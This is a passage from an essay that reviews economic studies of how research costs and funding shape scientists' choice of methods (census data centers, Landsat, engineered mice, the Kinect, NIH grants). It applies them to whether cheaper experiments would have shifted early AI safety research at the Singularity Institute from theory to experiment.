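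The financial evidence is also uneven. MAPS printed its accounts in its newsletters, so its early income is much easier to follow than the others', but those newsletters were also appeals for money. Borrowed laboratories and unpaid doctors made most of the cheap experiments possible, but they don't appear in any budget.

| Case | Early money, in 2002 dollars | Method | Main audience | Did the thing studied exist? |
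|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | About $68,000 a year in the late 1980s; $38,000 in 1991–92 | Animal and human safety studies, then clinical trials | FDA | Yes, but the law restricted access |
| Foresight Institute and Drexler | No early figure; $113,000 in 2010 | Theory, calculation and popular writing | The public, then skeptical chemists | No |
| De Grey | No early figure; $3.1 million pledge in 2006 | Papers and a prize, then laboratory work | Donors and biologists | Yes, though the treatments did not |
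| AIDS community trials | No figure; doctors' own practices and a drug company | Clinical trials | FDA, doctors and patients | Yes |
| Foundations of quantum physics | No figure; university salaries and borrowed equipment | Theorems, informal essays and an experiment | Other physicists | Yes |

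## Measured effects of research costs on what scientists do

Economists have used much larger samples than five case histories, though they compare individual scientists rather than movements. They look for natural experiments, in which research became cheaper for some scientists but not others for reasons unrelated to the scientists' own plans. The main examples involve census records, satellite images, laboratory mice and a video game controller. In each case, people did more research with whatever had become cheaper. It is much harder to tell whether anyone gave up one method for another, which is what the claim about early AI safety concerns.

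### Census records and economists

*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) comes closest to measuring a change of method. It tracks 10,060 economists who did mostly empirical work, to see what changed when a Federal Statistical Research Data Center opened at their own university. For most of the period studied, researchers could analyze the US Census Bureau's confidential records on individual firms and workers only in these secure rooms, 31 of which opened around the country between 1994 and 2019. Economists elsewhere could still travel to a center or find a co-author who had access, so a local center mainly saved them time and trouble.

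A simple comparison of economists who used the records with those who didn't would prove little, because the users might have been better researchers or had bigger grants. Nagaraj and Tranchero used a method called difference in differences, which works like this:

1. Compare the same economists before and after a center opens. This removes lasting differences in ability. But economics as a whole was becoming more empirical (the share of theoretical papers in top journals fell from 50.7 percent in 1963 to 19.1 percent in 2011), so some of the change would have happened anyway.
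2. Measure the change over the same years among economists at similarly ranked universities with no center, and subtract it. Suppose that 1,000 economists with a new center go from 126 top papers a year to 160, while 1,000 without one go from 126 to 137. The center gets credit for 34 minus 11, or 23 papers.
3. Check that the two groups were moving in parallel beforehand. If the first group was already pulling ahead, the subtraction would credit the center with a rise that began without it. Nagaraj and Tranchero found no such head start.
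4. Find out why the centers opened where and when they did. Administrators said in interviews that the National Science Foundation wanted to spread them across the country, and some openings slipped by years. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley, which is fairly close, already had one.
5. Look for an effect where there should be none. If the host universities had simply become richer, their economic theorists should have benefited too. The centers had no measurable effect on theorists.

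The figures in step 2 are invented, except for the starting level of 126 and the answer of 23, which Nagaraj and Tranchero found. Their other results, converted to papers per 1,000 empirical economists per year, were as follows.

| Type of paper | Average | Change after a center opened |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the confidential records | 5 | +5.8 |
| Appears in a top journal | 126 | +23 |
| Mentions quasi-experimental methods | 23 | +6.3 |
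| Mentions administrative data | 6 | +3.3 |
| Mentions survey data | 18 | No clear change |
| Mentions experiments | 7 | No clear change |

Quasi-experimental methods include difference in differences. The last four rows leave out papers that used the confidential records, so they show economists taking up similar methods and data in their other work. The rise of 6.3 is about 27 percent of the average, but in a department with 50 empirical economists it amounts to about one extra paper every three years. It is also one of the less certain results, because Nagaraj and Tranchero identified methods from words in titles and abstracts, and some economists may only have become more likely to mention methods they already used.

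All of these economists were already empirical researchers. Nagaraj and Tranchero classified people by their first five papers, so a theorist who later switched to empirical work would still have counted as a theorist. The host departments also did not become more empirical overall. Access to the data seems to have changed which empirical studies economists did without turning many theorists into empiricists. If the same was true in AI safety, Yudkowsky would still have written essays and de Blanc would still have proved theorems even with cheaper experiments. However, census records may have been less relevant to most economic theorists than a learning program was to Yudkowsky's questions.

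Economists who never used the records also published more after a center opened. Their gains were about a quarter smaller than those of the whole group, and went to economists who cited research based on the records or had more colleagues using them. So part of the benefit came from working near people with different research habits. The Singularity Institute's staff had no such people nearby for most of its early history, and cheaper computers would not have changed that.

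### Satellite images

Landsat is a US program that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. In 1985 the government handed it to a private company, which charged $4,400 an image and did not let buyers share them. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan worked out in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020) that a typical study needed at least six images. The price of six images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

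The price was the same for every part of the Earth, so the comparison was between areas with many usable images from before 1985 and areas with few. Clouds and technical faults had caused this difference. Cheaper access should have helped research on the well-photographed areas more, and the number of papers per area there did rise by a factor of three relative to the poorly photographed areas. The number of highly cited papers rose by a factor of six. These multiples apply to small numbers, since the average was only 0.15 papers per area per year.

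The Landsat study is good evidence that price affects how much people use a tool, but poor evidence about whether it affects their choice of method. Nagaraj and colleagues counted papers that mentioned Landsat, so the count would rise by one whether a geographer switched from surveying forests on foot to using satellite images or had always used satellites and could now afford a second study.

Many of the extra papers came from newcomers. Growth was fastest at lower-ranked universities and outside rich countries. Papers with no author who had used Landsat before 1995 introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for papers by established users. One group in China used the images to study the freshwater snails that spread a parasitic disease in Sichuan. Nagaraj and colleagues had no comparison group for these patterns as good as the cloudy areas, so other changes in world science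 may explain some of them.

### Mice and a game controller

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for medical research, called Cre-lox and Onco. Scientists who wanted a license had to report their progress every year and give DuPont a share of any commercial product. Developing a new mouse instead took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, persuaded DuPont to let academics use the mice under a simple, free license.

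A third kind of engineered mouse, the "knock-out", served as a comparison because the University of Utah had patented it but never enforced the patent, so access to it did not change. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) took 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse and counted later citations to them as a proxy for use of the mouse. After the agreements, citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose 30 percent relative to the others. Citations rose 38 percent among scientists who had not cited the same mouse before and 13 percent among those who had, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

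The kind of research that grew depended on which obstacle was removed. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and citations to them in basic science journals more than doubled, with no change in applied journals. That estimate is fragile because only 28 of the papers were about Cre-lox mice. Laboratories could already get Onco mice, but DuPont's claims on later products had made applied work risky. Citations to Onco mice rose in applied journals instead, by 57 percent. The final version, *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), reached the same general conclusion, that easier access brought in new researchers and more varied research.

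The fourth case is the closest to AI. In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 game controller that tracks a player's movements, and within days hobbyists had connected it to an ordinary computer. Researchers in computer science and electrical engineering could now track motion without expensive equipment. Microsoft had not designed it for them, so they could hardly have planned for it. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, research technology, and researchers' trajectories*, found that researchers then produced more work and moved further from their previous topics. The effect was stronger among researchers new to motion sensing.

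The Kinect also came with a working solution to a difficult problem in computer vision, so it reduced both the skill and the money a project required. The study cannot show which reduction mattered more. The language models that safety researchers now rent are similar, because a graduate student can test one without knowing how to build it.

In the last three cases, much of the change came from people entering an area rather than from established users switching methods. A fall in price can therefore change a field's methods without persuading anyone already in the field to switch. This pattern fits AI safety after 2015, when many of the people running experiments were new to the field, better than it fits an institute where the same researcher set the direction for two decades.

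### Paying scientists to change

Lower prices leave scientists to decide whether to do something new. The economist Kyle Myers studied what happens when a funder tries to pay scientists to change direction. The NIH sometimes sets aside grant money for a particular subject, and Myers compared those subjects with the previous work of scientists who might apply. "The Elasticity of Science" (2020) reports that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change subject even slightly.

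Myers measured only changes of topic, but changing methods is probably at least as hard. A biologist who moves from one disease to another can keep the same laboratory and most of the same skills, whereas someone who moves from proofs to experiments has to replace both. On this evidence, a modest donation to the Singularity Institute would not have turned a theorist there into an experimenter, even if the donor had requested the change.

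The conditions attached to funding can also affect what scientists do with it. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and lets people change course, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary NIH grants, which have short review cycles and fixed goals. The Howard Hughes group produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more new lines of research. Because the institute chooses people it expects to do well, the comparison depends on how well the study matched the two groups.

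Yudkowsky's donors gave him even more freedom, and he used it to continue with theory. Freedom helps people explore directions they already find interesting, and he did not find small experiments interesting.

### Whether the findings apply to the Singularity Institute

The natural experiments involve falls in price, whereas the usual story about the institute is about low income. Suppose a year of essays costs $32,000 and an experiment costs $64,000, so choosing the experiment means giving up two years of essays. If the experiment's price halves, choosing it means giving up only one year of essays, and some people will switch. If the institute's income doubles instead, it can afford more of both, but an experiment still means giving up two years of essays, so the institute has no new reason to prefer one to the other.

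Even a strong effect of price on the choice of method would not show that donations have the same effect. The exception is an experiment that costs more than the whole budget, because extra income can then make it possible, much as a price cut would. This exception could have applied to large robots, but hardly to a small test on a desktop computer, which the institute could have afforded by the end of 2004.

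In a rough comparison, Nagaraj and Tranchero estimated that $100,000 spent on a data center shared by several universities led to 3.14 extra papers in top journals. An earlier estimate for the same sum in research grants to an economist was 0.48. The comparison is about output and depends on many assumptions, but it suggests that a funder who wants more empirical work may do better to make data cheap than to give grants to individuals.

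Salaries are another difference. Most of the scientists in these studies already drew a salary from a university or another employer, so the images or mice were a large part of the cost of a new project. At the institute, the researcher was the main expense. Free computers would have cut the cost of a year of desktop experiments by only 6 percent, so a price cut like Landsat's could not have helped the institute much. Volunteers or cheaper programmers would have helped more.

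The studies also leave out people like Yudkowsky almost completely. Nagaraj and Tranchero's economists belonged to a professional association and published in journals. Even the newcomers to Landsat had published a paper, usually from a university or research institute. Making data available also does not guarantee that outsiders can use it. Economists more than about five miles from a data center seldom used one unless they had outside funding, which they often needed to pay an assistant to go there for them. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, found that most users of the records are still established researchers at prestigious institutions.

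The hobbyists who opened up the Kinect are a counterexample. They did not need a university, because they could buy the device in shops and enjoyed taking it apart. Self-taught researchers may also find it easier to change direction than the scientists Myers studied, since they have no laboratory to refit and no grant committee expecting more of the same. The institute's staff had little equipment to abandon in 2004, but they would have had to give up a belief about which work came first, and none of these studies measures how difficult that is.

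None of these studies covers computing time or access to AI models, which are what a safety researcher would buy. The price of a useful experiment on AI has fallen greatly since 2012, but it fell for everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants might instead allow a test of whether income affects the choice of method. Most applicants were turned down, and some must have narrowly missed. A study could compare the papers that narrow winners and narrow losers wrote before applying and after the grants ended, when the winners were no longer obliged to work on a particular project. If the winners had moved toward experiments and the losers had not, that would be much better evidence that money changes method than anything in the institute's history. However, with so few applicants near the cutoff, the comparison could detect only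 a large effect.
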